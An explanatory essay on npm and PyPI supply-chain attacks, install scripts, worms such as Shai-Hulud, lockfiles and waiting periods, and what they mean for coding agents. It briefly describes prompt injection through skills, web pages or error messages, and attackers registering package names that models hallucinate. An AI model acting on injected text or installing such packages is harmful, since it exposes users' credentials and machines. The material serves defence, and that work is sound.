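# Lessons from package ecosystem security for the adoption of autonomous coding agents

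## What do package managers and coding agents have in common?

A package manager is a program that downloads other people's code and installs it for use in a software project. The code is published in units called packages, and the packages a project needs are its dependencies. Authors upload their packages to a registry, a public server from which anyone can download them. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, which is the name of both a package manager and its registry. Python programmers use the package manager pip and the registry PyPI. npm is the biggest registry. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 3.57 million packages and about seven billion downloads a week.

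A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and installs software to complete a task. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents use package managers, just as human programmers do, but they also load written instructions, bundles of scripts and add-on programs from strangers. They therefore have the same problem package managers have had for years, which is that strangers' software ends up running on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

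Almost anyone can publish a package. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu et al., 2019) describes how a person could publish on npm by opening an account and running one command in the folder that held the code. The first person to publish a package becomes its maintainer, who can release new versions and add other maintainers. npm did not require the upload to be linked to the project's public source repository, where a team keeps its code and the history of its changes. An attacker who got into a maintainer's npm account could therefore publish code that appeared nowhere in the public source. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source repository and build process produced a package, were developed later to address this gap.

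### One install command, step by step

When a programmer types `npm install` in a project folder, npm uses a file called package.json, which lists the project's direct dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. Version numbers have three parts. npm recommends that authors raise the third number for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature, and the first for a change that breaks existing uses. The range ^1.0.0 accepts any later 1.x release, while ~2.2.0 accepts only later 2.2 releases. npm first resolves each range to one specific version, usually the newest that fits if nothing else constrains the choice.

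A lockfile or a waiting period can keep npm from installing a newly published package version. A lockfile records the exact version and cryptographic hash of every dependency. The hash is a short fingerprint that npm computes from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. According to npm's documentation, npm installs exactly the versions in the lockfile if they still satisfy the project's version ranges. A waiting period, also called a cooldown or minimum release age, blocks versions published less than a set time ago. npm has a setting for this, measured in days, but it is off by default.

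npm then does the same for the dependencies of the dependencies, and for theirs, until nothing is missing. A dependency that another dependency brings in is transitive. In an example from npm's documentation, package A needs B and C, B also needs C, and C needs D. A programmer who asks for A gets four packages, and the project's own list never mentions D. If B needs version 1 of D and C needs version 2, npm installs both.

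Next, npm downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it into a folder called node_modules. No package code has run yet. npm then runs any install scripts, which are commands shipped inside a package for the package manager to run during installation. The three main ones are preinstall, install and postinstall, which run in that order. *Why Installing an npm Package Can Execute Code on Your Machine*, published by NodeSource, a company that sells tools for running JavaScript, describes some legitimate uses. Some libraries have to compile C or C++ code for the programmer's operating system, while others download a ready-made binary or generate files that they need.

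For most of its history, npm ran these scripts without asking the user, and with all the permissions of whoever had typed the command. npm 12, which GitHub (npm's owner) released in July 2026, skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. At the end of the install, it lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. npm records approvals in package.json, by default only for the exact version the programmer reviewed. GitHub explained in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that the block also covers packages that declare no script but contain a binding.gyp file, because npm used to start a build for those automatically.

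In the last step, the project's own code imports the package, or loads it for use, which also runs code. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) traces this process in Python. The first time a program imports a module, Python runs all of the module's top-level statements, which can read files, open network connections or start other programs before the application calls any of the package's functions. JavaScript modules behave in much the same way. Blocking install scripts therefore prevents a stranger's code from running during installation, but not during import.

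So far attackers have mostly run their code at installation rather than on import, at least in Python, where the usual equivalent of an install script is code in a file called setup.py. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a three-month search of new PyPI packages in which an automated detector found 219 malicious packages, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. Of these, 94.4% attacked during installation, 4.2% on import, and the rest while the program was running. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a catalogue of malicious code in Python packages, has 155 entries for code that runs at installation and 25 for code that runs on import. Attackers probably chose installation more because it was easiest than because they needed it. If install scripts are blocked, an attacker can put the same code where the import will run it, and people generally install packages in order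 to import them.

### How much trust one install involves

Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to data ending in April 2018, which explains why security researchers worry about a single install command. These figures are dated, but they come from the standard measurement of npm's scale, by Zimmermann and colleagues. They counted each package's direct and transitive dependencies, which they called its implicitly trusted packages, and everyone with publishing rights to at least one of those dependencies.

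Few developers had chosen those 79 packages themselves. The average package in 2018 had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but each of those had dependencies too, so a small rise in direct dependencies produced a much larger rise in indirect ones. Packages also varied widely in how many maintainers they relied on. Among the 10,000 most popular, only about 30% relied on more than ten, while 643 relied on more than a hundred.

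A more recent count looks similar, though the two are hard to compare. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, found an average of 83.7 dependencies across 50 widely used npm packages. That total includes development dependencies, which only a package's own developers need and which Zimmermann and colleagues left out of their average. The sample is also small for a number that varies this much (the standard deviation was 134.6). The comparison across languages is probably more useful. Popular Java packages averaged about 80 dependencies by the same method and Python packages about 10, so large trees are neither unique to npm nor unavoidable.

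Few npm packages use install scripts; Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 2.2%. If scripts were spread evenly, a dependency tree of 79 packages would contain one or two packages with them. This estimate is crude, and it only reflects ordinary use. An attacker who takes over a package can add an install script to the next version, and before npm 12 that script would have run on the machine of everyone who installed that version.

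### A coding agent at work on one task

Now suppose the programmer opens Claude Code in the same folder and types "fix the failing tests". A coding agent consists of a language model, which picks the next action, and a surrounding program, which carries it out and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and checking the result, which repeats until the task is done. Here the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

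Before it starts a task, a coding agent loads any instruction file in the project, which is a text file it reads and follows automatically. Claude Code uses one called CLAUDE.md, and can instead read AGENTS.md, a format shared between agents. According to the format's own site, more than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. The site's sample file begins with setup commands, the first of which installs the project's dependencies. So an agent can install packages because of a line in the repository, even if the user never mentioned packages.

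The agent may also have skills and MCP servers. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Claude Code loads short descriptions of the user's skills at the start of each session, and loads a skill's full text when it looks relevant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Anthropic notes in its glossary that Claude Code starts a local MCP server as a process, using a command in a configuration file. Users can install skills and MCP servers individually or in a bundle called a plugin. Users often find these in a marketplace, which is a catalogue of skills, plugins or editor extensions.

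Suppose the error output from the failing tests shows that a package is missing. The agent can run `npm install` with the package's name, and every step of the install sequence happens as it would for a person. The agent may also choose a package that neither the user nor the project has named. Language models sometimes invent package names that no registry holds, known as hallucinated packages, and an attacker could register one of these names.

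By default, a coding agent runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Anthropic says Claude Code can use "any command you could run", and its list includes package managers. In practice, agent makers add controls that restrict the agent further. Claude Code can ask before each command, or it can leave most of the reviewing to a second model that blocks risky actions. OpenAI starts Codex with network access off and, on a local machine, inside a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that typically confines it to the project folder. An agent without network access can't fetch anything from a registry until someone grants it access. But a user who approves an install is approving a command without having looked at the packages it will bring in, just as most programmers didn't look at them when they typed the command themselves.

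### The structure they share

When a person asks a package manager or coding agent for one thing, the program automatically fetches code or instructions that strangers wrote. The person has reviewed little of this material, but it takes effect with access to that person's files, network connection and saved credentials.

Agents can also have dependency chains several links long. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.43 million public skills and found that a skill may depend on ordinary packages, other skills, or outside services such as MCP servers. Package managers keep a machine-readable list of dependencies, but a skill has no standard place for one, so a dependency might appear in its metadata, in a script or in the middle of its instructions. More than 70% of the npm packages these skills needed came in through another skill they reused, so someone who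 read only the first skill would have missed them.

The similarity is closest when an agent runs a package manager, since the same event happens with a different user. It is also close for a local MCP server, which is a program that starts on the user's machine. It is looser for instructions, because a computer executes an install script exactly as written, while a sentence in a skill has an effect only if the model acts on it. Attackers have found that they can often get models to act. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction, and it can appear in a web page or an error message as easily as in a skill.

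### What attackers want from a developer's machine

Unlike most people's computers, programmers' computers hold access keys for cloud services, database passwords and, often, tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program log in without a person typing a password. Build servers, which automatically test and publish software, hold many of the same secrets and run installs all day with nobody watching.

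Some attackers try to steal money or computing power directly. Guo and colleagues mention event-stream, an npm package with two million weekly downloads that an attacker used to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. *DySec* (Mehedi, 2025) describes an attack through a package called phpass, which built its harmful code during installation and then sent the machine's environment variables to the attacker. These are settings that running programs can read, and developers often keep cloud keys in them.

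The right to publish is more useful to an attacker than any of these, because it lets them turn one victim into many. In July 2018 someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. Its install script tried to send files from each victim's computer to a remote server. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that more than 100,000 packages relied on eslint-scope, counting those that used it only for development, and that 347 other packages had an even wider reach. They also found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages. The 20 most influential could together reach over half of npm. Attackers have since automated the theft of credentials. Stéphane Robert describes on a personal blog how a worm called Shai-Hulud stole secrets from build servers and used them to compromise dozens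 more packages.

The harm an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on what the registry lets the token do. Until recently, npm offered tokens that skipped two-factor authentication, the second check (such as a code from a phone) that normally protects an account. Anyone holding one could change a package's maintainers, create more tokens and publish new versions. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) scheduled the end of these powers, with account changes ending in early August and direct publishing around January 2027. It points maintainers to two replacements. In trusted publishing, an automated build publishes the package using a short-lived credential tied to the build's identity instead of a stored token. In staged publishing, the registry holds back an uploaded version until a person approves its release.

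Registries added protections like these piece by piece, often after the attacks had begun. Which of their early mistakes are being repeated with coding agents, and where does the comparison fail? Which of these protections could still be added to agents early?

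## How did installing a package come to run its author's code?

Install scripts exist because some packages aren't ready to use when they are downloaded. The simplest way for an author to distribute C or C++ code was to ship the source with a command that compiled it on the user's machine. npm defended install scripts on these grounds in its 2016 *Package install scripts vulnerability*, adding that the feature had existed "since the very beginning". According to Robert, `npm install` ran any package author's code for sixteen years.

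But a package with nothing to compile, such as one that only formats dates, can have an install script too. The script runs because the package is in the dependency tree, even if the project never uses the package.

### Python, Ruby, Rust and Go

Python began with much the same arrangement. Authors published a source distribution, an archive containing their code and a setup.py file. That file was an ordinary Python program that described and built the package, and pip had to run it to install the package.

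In 2013 the Python community adopted the wheel, a package format in which the author builds the package before uploading it. pip installs a wheel by unpacking it and copying the files into place, without running any of the package's code. But authors can choose not to upload a wheel. If the version pip selects has no wheel that fits the user's machine, pip falls back to the source distribution and runs its build code. An attacker can therefore get code to run at installation by leaving the wheel out.

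Ruby's package manager, RubyGems, runs a script called extconf.rb when it installs a package that includes C code. The script inspects the machine and writes instructions for the compiler. In Rust, an author can include a program called build.rs, which the package manager Cargo compiles and runs before it compiles the package. Cargo does this when the programmer builds the project, so a malicious build.rs can do harm then but not when the package is downloaded.

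Go has no equivalent step. Its designers set out to ensure that neither downloading nor building a package would run the package's code. A package author who needs generated files has to generate them in advance and publish the results. The package's code first runs when the programmer runs the finished program or its tests. Go shows that a popular language can do without install scripts, though it had an easier problem to solve because most Go packages contain only Go code, which the Go compiler can handle by itself.

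### The worm warning of 2016

On January 1, 2016 a programmer named Sam Saccone worked out how someone could use npm's install scripts to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. He sent npm, which was then an independent company, a description and a working demonstration three days later. The warning became public in March, when the CERT Coordination Center, a US-government-sponsored group that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued vulnerability note VU#319816. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) lists the three features of npm that made the worm possible:

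- Projects usually accept a range of versions, so they pick up new releases automatically.
- npm kept users logged in until they logged out, so an install script could publish packages in the user's name.
- Nearly everyone used the same registry, and anything published there was available to all of them at once.

Saccone's worm would start when one maintainer was tricked into installing an infected package. The package's install script would publish a new package from the maintainer's account, also with an install script. It would then add this new package as a dependency of every other package the maintainer could publish, and release each of those again with the version number of a bug fix. Most projects that used them would accept a bug fix at their next install. Any maintainers who installed these releases would spread the worm further.

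npm answered within a week that scripts were working as intended and that it had no plans for a fix. In its formal statement to CERT/CC, the company described this as a decision "balancing security against utility". It argued that any measure short of disabling scripts would mean trying to predict what a given script would do, which it compared to the halting problem, the proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. This is a good argument against relying on a scanner to spot bad scripts. It doesn't count against asking the user before a script runs, because that requires no prediction.

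npm's plan was to react quickly. It could stop all publishing while people went on installing, and it could return infected packages to their last good versions. npm also said that it monitored how often people published, so a spreading worm would set off alarms. Reviewing every package by hand, as app stores do, would have been prohibitively expensive in its view. Users who disagreed with the decision could turn scripts off with a setting called `ignore-scripts`.

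CERT/CC said it knew of no practical solution and suggested that maintainers log out after publishing, fix their dependency versions and install with scripts disabled. In *Defeating the npm worm*, Bruant objected that each measure depended on people changing a default, which most people don't do. People who started using npm the following year would never have seen the warnings. He also pointed out that a worm could avoid triggering npm's alarm by publishing at a normal rate.

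Bruant proposed confining scripts instead of turning them off. He thought that if they were off, people would run them by hand without reading them and be infected by the worm anyway. A script that compiles code needs to write to the project folder, but it has no reason to read the rest of the disk or edit package.json. He built a demonstration with Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated environments. In it, a test worm failed to add itself to the project and couldn't reach the user's home folder, where npm stored the login. He suggested that npm offer confinement as an option for a year or so, to find out which packages broke, and then make it the default.

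### The rejected proposal of 2021

In November 2021, after attackers had put malware into coa and rc, two npm packages with a combined 23 million weekly downloads, a contributor proposed that npm stop running install scripts unless the user allowed them. npm's *Transition to a model where install scripts must be explicitly allowed*, also known as RFC 488, includes a count of how many packages used the feature. There were 12,035 out of about two million, or 0.6%. The better-known estimate of 2.2% comes from Zahan and colleagues (2022), who examined 1.63 million packages in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*

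On either figure, the proposal would have left at least 97% of packages unaffected. It had 369 thumbs-up votes, but npm rejected it as too disruptive, as Magee (2026) recounts in *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal that later replaced it. The objection was stronger than the percentages suggest, because projects have so many dependencies. Even if only 0.6% of packages had install scripts, and these were spread evenly, a project with 80 dependencies would have roughly a 40% chance of including at least one.

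The 2021 proposal also answered the common objection that blocking scripts is pointless because users will run the package's code anyway. Often they don't, or they run it on a different machine. A team that writes its server in Ruby might use npm only for code that runs in visitors' browsers, where it can't read the developers' files. Some companies have build machines that assemble software without running it. Scripts also run before a programmer can correct a mistake, such as typing `npm install canvsa` instead of `canvas` and getting a malicious package of that name. And a package with a script is easier to slip past a reviewer, because an attacker only needs to add it to the lockfile, which few people read. A package that does its damage on import also needs a visible line of code that imports it.

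### Shai-Hulud

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which followed much of Saccone's outline, reached npm. It ran from a postinstall script, stole maintainers' publishing tokens, and automatically released infected versions of their other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to npm's 2026 proposal *Make install scripts opt-in* (RFC 868). Saccone had imagined the worm creating a new package and adding it as a dependency everywhere, but Shai-Hulud put the malicious code directly in packages that people already used.

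A second wave came in November 2025 and spread to hundreds more packages. This time the attackers used preinstall, the first script to run, so an install that failed halfway could still infect the machine. More waves followed in 2026. *The Developer Is the New Perimeter* (Trent, 2026) lists what recent versions of the malware collect, including publishing tokens, cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the configuration files of AI coding tools. The malware often posts this material in public repositories that it creates under the victim's GitHub account.

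npm had said in 2016 that it would keep re-evaluating the tradeoff between the usefulness of scripts and the risk of worms. By 2026 the evidence on the risk had changed a great deal. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, an article for the security company Socket, writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on the registry since late 2025 ran at install time. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the named cases support the general point. They include the March 2026 compromise of Axios, in which the attackers added a dependency that the Axios code never imported, purely for its postinstall script.

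### npm changes its default

Jamie Magee, a contributor to npm, opened the new proposal on May 14, 2026. npm's maintainers merged Magee's code for the new default on June 3, accepted the proposal on June 8, and released npm 12 on July 8. The change took eight weeks once the maintainers wanted it, after npm had declined to make it for ten years.

The attacks were probably the main reason for the change, but it had also become easier to make. Many packages that used to compile code on the user's machine now publish compiled binaries. The author publishes one small package per platform and lists them all as optional dependencies, and npm installs only the one that matches the user's computer. esbuild, a popular tool for bundling JavaScript, works this way. A stable programming interface called Node-API also lets one compiled file work across many versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript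 outside a browser, so authors have fewer binaries to build.

The plan for the change was gentler than the 2021 version, too. npm 11 got the new approval commands first, and it still ran scripts but listed the ones nobody had reviewed. GitHub told developers to do a normal install with version 11.16 or later, read the warnings and approve the scripts they needed before upgrading.

Other JavaScript package managers had already turned dependency scripts off:

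| Package manager | Dependency scripts off by default since |
|---|---|
| Bun | Its first public release, July 2022, except for a built-in list of trusted packages, now about 400 |
| Deno | It began supporting npm packages, which became a stable feature in November 2022 |
| pnpm | Version 10, January 2025 |
| Yarn | Version 4.14, April 2026 |
| npm | Version 12, July 2026 |

npm's proposal is wrong that Yarn has blocked scripts by default since version 2 in 2020. Yarn announced on April 17, 2026 that its `enableScripts` setting "now defaults to `false`", and its older documentation lists the setting as `true`. Yarn did let users turn scripts off much earlier, for all packages or for individual ones, which may explain the mistake. The proposal calls npm "the last holdout", which was true, but Yarn had changed its default only four weeks before Magee opened the proposal. For most of the previous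 decade, npm and Yarn, the two oldest of these package managers, both ran package authors' scripts by default.

Bun's list of trusted packages spares users from approving well-known packages, but an attacker who takes over one of those packages could run a script on the machine of any Bun user who installs it.

### How the new allowlist works

npm 12 stores its decisions in a field of package.json called `allowScripts`. A package can have one of three states. If the entry is `true`, npm runs the package's scripts. If it is `false`, npm skips them without comment. If there is no entry, npm skips them and prints a warning. The difference between `false` and no entry is useful to a team, because it separates packages that someone has looked at and turned down from packages that nobody has looked at yet. npm reads only the project's own package.json for this purpose, so a dependency can't approve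 itself.

By default, npm doesn't fail an installation when it skips a script. As Gooding explains, a package that needed to compile something will install normally, then fail when the program tries to load a file that doesn't exist. npm has an optional strict setting that stops the installation instead. According to pnpm's *Build Settings*, pnpm is strict by default and stops when it reaches a package whose scripts nobody has approved or rejected. npm's default makes upgrading easier, but it can leave a programmer with an error that is hard to trace to its cause.

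An approval normally covers one exact version, so a team that approves version 0.34.0 of sharp, an image-processing package, has to review it again when upgrading to 0.35.0. An approval can list several exact versions, but npm doesn't accept ranges because they would include future versions that nobody could have reviewed. A denial always applies to every version, so a team doesn't have to repeat it at each release. If an approval and a denial conflict, the denial takes precedence. A team can also approve a package by name alone, which is more convenient but means trusting whatever the author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, publishes next.

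Package names turned out to be a poor basis for these decisions because attackers can fake them in two ways. First, npm lets a project install a package under an alias, so a package called naughty can sit in a folder called trusted. Second, the registry doesn't check that the package.json inside a package archive matches the information it shows to the public, so an archive published as naughty can contain a package.json that gives its name as trusted. Researchers call this second flaw manifest confusion. According to npm, it became public in 2023 and was still there in 2026.

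npm's solution is to ignore what a package claims about itself. It compares each approval with the identity it worked out when it decided what to download, which it records in the lockfile. For a package from the registry, this is the real name and version. For code from a Git repository, it is the repository and the exact commit, and for a file from elsewhere, it is the full address.

npm blocks the scripts of packages bundled inside another package's archive, and users can't yet approve those scripts. npm never downloaded these packages separately, so it has no independent record of what they are.

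### Should an approval cover the script itself?

On the proposal's discussion page, Bruno Borges asked why npm should keep install scripts at all and argued that any approval system was just a guardrail around a feature that shouldn't exist. Leo Balter replied that a small number of legitimate packages still needed them and had no clean way to migrate.

Allan Oricil wanted to keep the feature but make approvals stricter. He suggested that each include a hash of the script file, so that npm would run only the exact code someone had reviewed. Magee objected that a script is a shell command and often has no single file to hash. One command may start several programs, each of which loads others, and npm would have to hash them all and rehash them whenever the user updated Node.js. Developers would constantly be asked to review scripts that hadn't really changed, and "people click through, and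 the signal disappears". Magee added that an exact version together with the lockfile's hash already fixes every byte of the package.

Oricil answered with a case that this doesn't cover. If an install script downloads a program from an address like example.com/tool/latest, the website's owner can replace that program at any time, while the package stays the same and its hash still matches. He was right, though he admitted that hashing the script wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the script wouldn't change. Approving a script that downloads something means trusting whoever controls the server for as long as the approval lasts.

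Magee had the stronger argument about hashes, but the worry about people clicking through approvals also applies, less strongly, to the system npm adopted. Every new version of an approved package needs a new approval, and the command `npm approve-scripts --all` approves everything on the list at once. Few packages have scripts, so most projects will have a short list, which should help. But Gooding notes that the list shows the command each script runs and not what the command does, such as whether it reads passwords or contacts a server. One contributor has proposed a report that would show this and flag scripts that have changed since the last approval.

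### What attackers can still use

The new default protects only people whose version of npm includes it. Node.js comes with a copy of npm, and in July 2026 npm's team hoped to add npm 12 to Node 24 and 26, but the decision belonged to the Node release team. Otherwise, most people would get the new default only with Node 27. Yarn's safe settings are also recent, so the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* tells the university's programmers to check that they have the latest version, and to configure those settings explicitly anyway.

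Even people who followed the 2016 advice weren't fully protected. GitHub disclosed that a package installed directly from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a program of the attacker's choosing in place of git, even with scripts disabled. npm 12 blocks this by refusing to install packages from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user allows it. It also blocks the binding.gyp method, which the Miasma attacks had used to get past scanners that looked only for install scripts.

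Python programmers still have to opt in to preventing packages from running build code. In pip, they can do this with `--only-binary :all:`, which refuses source distributions. Two days after npm accepted Magee's proposal, a developer at OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, cited it as the reason for turning on the equivalent setting in uv, another Python installer. The developer had to include an exception to get the application to run.

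Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop attackers from taking over maintainers' accounts and publishing from them, which is how the Shai-Hulud and Miasma waves began. It does make a stolen account less useful to them, because the malicious version can no longer run during installation on a machine where nobody has approved it.

The biggest remaining path is import, and two of the attacks that npm's proposal gives as reasons for the change used it. In the 2018 event-stream attack, the attacker put the code in an ordinary module of flatmap-stream, a dependency added to event-stream for the attack, and it ran when another program imported it. The proposal wrongly describes this as a malicious postinstall script. The code in the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and 17 other packages was also in the packages' normal modules. It ended up in websites, where it ran in visitors' browsers and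 redirected cryptocurrency payments. The proposal wrongly attributes this attack to postinstall scripts too, and contradicts itself by saying in one passage that the packages had never needed install scripts and in another that they already had them.

npm 12 would have stopped neither attack. The chalk and debug group had more than two billion weekly downloads between them, far more than Axios, so this isn't a minor exception. npm had warned about it in 2016, when it told users that turning scripts off would not protect them if they went on to load a malicious package into their own code.

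## What do lockfiles and waiting periods protect against?

Lockfiles and waiting periods take effect before npm 12's block on install scripts because they influence which version the package manager picks. They can therefore keep a malicious version off the machine altogether, even one that attacks on import.

### How a bad release reaches a project

When a programmer adds a package, npm by default records a caret range such as ^1.2.0, which accepts any later 1.x release. Ranges let a bug fix reach every project that accepts it without anyone editing a file, but they let malicious releases spread in the same way.

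Suppose a project uses a date-formatting package with the range ^1.2.0 and has been tested with version 1.2.0. An attacker steals the maintainer's npm token and publishes a malicious version 1.2.1 that looks like a bug fix. The next morning a new colleague downloads the project and runs `npm install`. If the project has no lockfile, npm installs 1.2.1 because it is the newest version in the range, even though nobody on the team changed anything. A build server that starts from an empty folder each time would also install 1.2.1 at its next build.

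### What a lockfile records

Besides each package's exact version and hash, npm's lockfile, package-lock.json, records the address npm got the package from, according to npm's documentation.

If the team had saved a lockfile with the project, the colleague would have received 1.2.0, because npm installs the locked version even when a newer one is available. The hash protects against a different attack, in which someone replaces the file behind a version the team already uses. npm computes the hash of each package it downloads, and the installation fails if that hash doesn't match the one in the lockfile.

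How strictly npm follows the lockfile depends on the command. If someone has changed a range in package.json so that the locked version no longer fits, `npm install` picks a new version and rewrites the lockfile, while `npm ci`, which is meant for build servers and other automated systems, stops with an error. According to npm's documentation, `npm ci` never writes to package.json or the lockfile, and it deletes any node_modules folder before it starts.

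Other package managers handle lockfiles differently. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools. Poetry, a Python package manager, stops by default if the lockfile is out of date. Pipenv, another Python tool, installs newer versions despite the lockfile and then silently updates it, unless the programmer uses a special option. Gradle, which Java programmers use, doesn't record hashes, so programmers can't use its lockfile to detect a swapped file. Go checks hashes automatically whenever it downloads a package, and Gamage and colleagues recommend its design as a model because programmers don't have to remember an extra command.

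### Where a lockfile stops helping

A lockfile records the package versions that the package manager selected, whether or not their code was safe. If the colleague had created the project's first lockfile on the morning after the attack, it would have listed 1.2.1 with a correct hash. Everyone who used that lockfile would have installed the same malware.

A lockfile also doesn't help when someone adds or updates a dependency, because npm then has to choose a version that isn't in the file yet. This happens when a coding agent installs a missing package in the middle of a task. Some updates are accidental. One developer told Gamage and colleagues that when an install goes wrong, people mostly delete the node_modules folder and the lockfile and try again. npm then chooses every version again.

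Lockfiles apply only to the project they belong to. Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* explains that npm ignores a library's lockfile when another project installs the library. Four of the six interviewed developers who didn't save lockfiles with their projects saw little point in doing so because they wrote libraries.

Some teams instead pin their dependencies by listing exact versions in package.json. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how npm would have resolved real projects' dependencies over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable code, as expected. But in projects with at least 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample, it also increased exposure to malicious updates. This happens because, when a project pins one version of a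 package and another dependency needs a newer one, npm can install both, and each copy may bring in further packages whose versions nobody has pinned.

He and colleagues found that coordinated pinning worked better. If the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, the average malicious update would spread nearly 30% less. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their whole pinned dependency tree on to users, which it doesn't.

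Even when a lockfile change is visible, reviewers often don't read it. All five npm and pnpm developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed found lockfiles too long and hard to read, and none of the 15 developers in the study looked at the hashes during review. Bram.us (2020) describes how the developer Liran Tal exploited this. In a project's lockfile, he changed the download address of a small package called ms to point to his own copy. The version number stayed the same, and GitHub doesn't always display changes to large lockfiles. The hash doesn't prevent this attack, because an attacker who can edit the lockfile can change the hash to match.

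Programs can do this checking better than people. Snyk recommends lockfile-lint, a tool that tests lockfiles against preset rules. npm 12 blocks installs from addresses outside the registry, which should also stop Tal's version of the attack.

### The Axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has more than 100 million weekly downloads, and Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's npm account. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, saw the attack as it happened and published a detailed timeline the same day.

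The Axios project normally published through an automated build, and for its main line of releases it had set up trusted publishing, which is safer than using a long-lived token. But the build still passed npm a long-lived token, and npm uses the token when it receives both. The attacker used a long-lived token to publish directly from the command line, and changed the account's email address. Huntress could not determine how the attacker had obtained the token. The maintainer wrote that he had two-factor authentication "on practically everything". Google's threat analysts also concluded that the attacker had compromised his account.

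The attacker added an unused package, plain-crypto-js, to Axios's dependencies. Huntress calls it a phantom dependency. Its postinstall script downloaded a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The trojan had versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's package.json with a harmless one, so anyone who looked in the folder later would have seen an ordinary cryptography library.

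| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | The attacker publishes a clean version of plain-crypto-js |
| March 30, 23:59 | The attacker publishes the malicious version, 4.2.1 |
| March 31, 00:05 | Socket's automated scanner flags 4.2.1 as malware |
| March 31, 00:21 | The attacker publishes Axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
| March 31, 00:23 | The first machine monitored by Huntress is infected, 89 seconds later |
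| March 31, 01:00 | The attacker publishes Axios 0.30.4, for projects on the older line |
| March 31, about 03:00 to 03:30 | npm removes both versions of Axios |

Trend Micro, another security company, says the attacker published a clean version first to avoid alarms about brand-new packages. Axios 1.14.1 was available for roughly three hours before its removal, which Endor Labs puts at about 03:00 and Huntress at about 03:30. In that time, at least 135 computers belonging to Huntress's customers contacted the attacker's server, and the total must have been higher.

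Nobody could have reviewed the release in 89 seconds. Huntress thinks the early infections came from build servers and developers' machines that used caret ranges without locked versions. A project with a lockfile from the day before would have been safe if it installed with `npm ci`, but not if it updated its dependencies that night.

The scanner had flagged plain-crypto-js 16 minutes before any version of Axios used it, but the package stayed on npm for more than three hours after that. A scanner's warning protects people only if their own tools check for it or the registry acts on it.

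### How a waiting period works

A waiting period gives the registry time to remove malicious versions before they are installed. With a seven-day wait, the package manager picks the newest version that is at least seven days old. Datadog calculates that 12 hours would have been enough to block both the Axios attack and s1ngularity, an earlier npm compromise in which the malicious versions were live for about four hours. The attacker's clean decoy would have made no difference, because the wait applies to each version separately.

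In November 2025, William Woodruff, who helped build trusted publishing for PyPI, made the best-known case for waiting periods. In eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). The sample is small, and people probably notice well-known attacks like these sooner than obscure ones. Most package managers added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026, and seven days has become the usual choice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days.

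A lockfile protects a project between updates, and a waiting period protects it during an update. Using both is especially useful for projects that update automatically. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, proposes new versions as they appear, and Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 56% of its configured schedules called for daily checks. Without a waiting period, such a bot can bring in a malicious version within hours.

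An update bot's waiting period can still let new releases through. A bot might wait a week before proposing a new version of one package, but then fetch a transitive dependency published ten minutes ago when it regenerates the lockfile. *Minimum release age*, a page in the documentation for the update bot Renovate, therefore advises teams to set a wait in the package manager as well. A bot can also measure age from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in GitHub's automated builds, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately.

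### How many attacks would a one-day wait stop?

PyPI (2025) says its staff handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. These times don't include any delay between a malicious package's release and its report. If there had been no such delay, a four-hour wait would have protected users from about 1,320 of 2,000 packages, a one-day wait from about 1,840, and a four-day wait from all of them.

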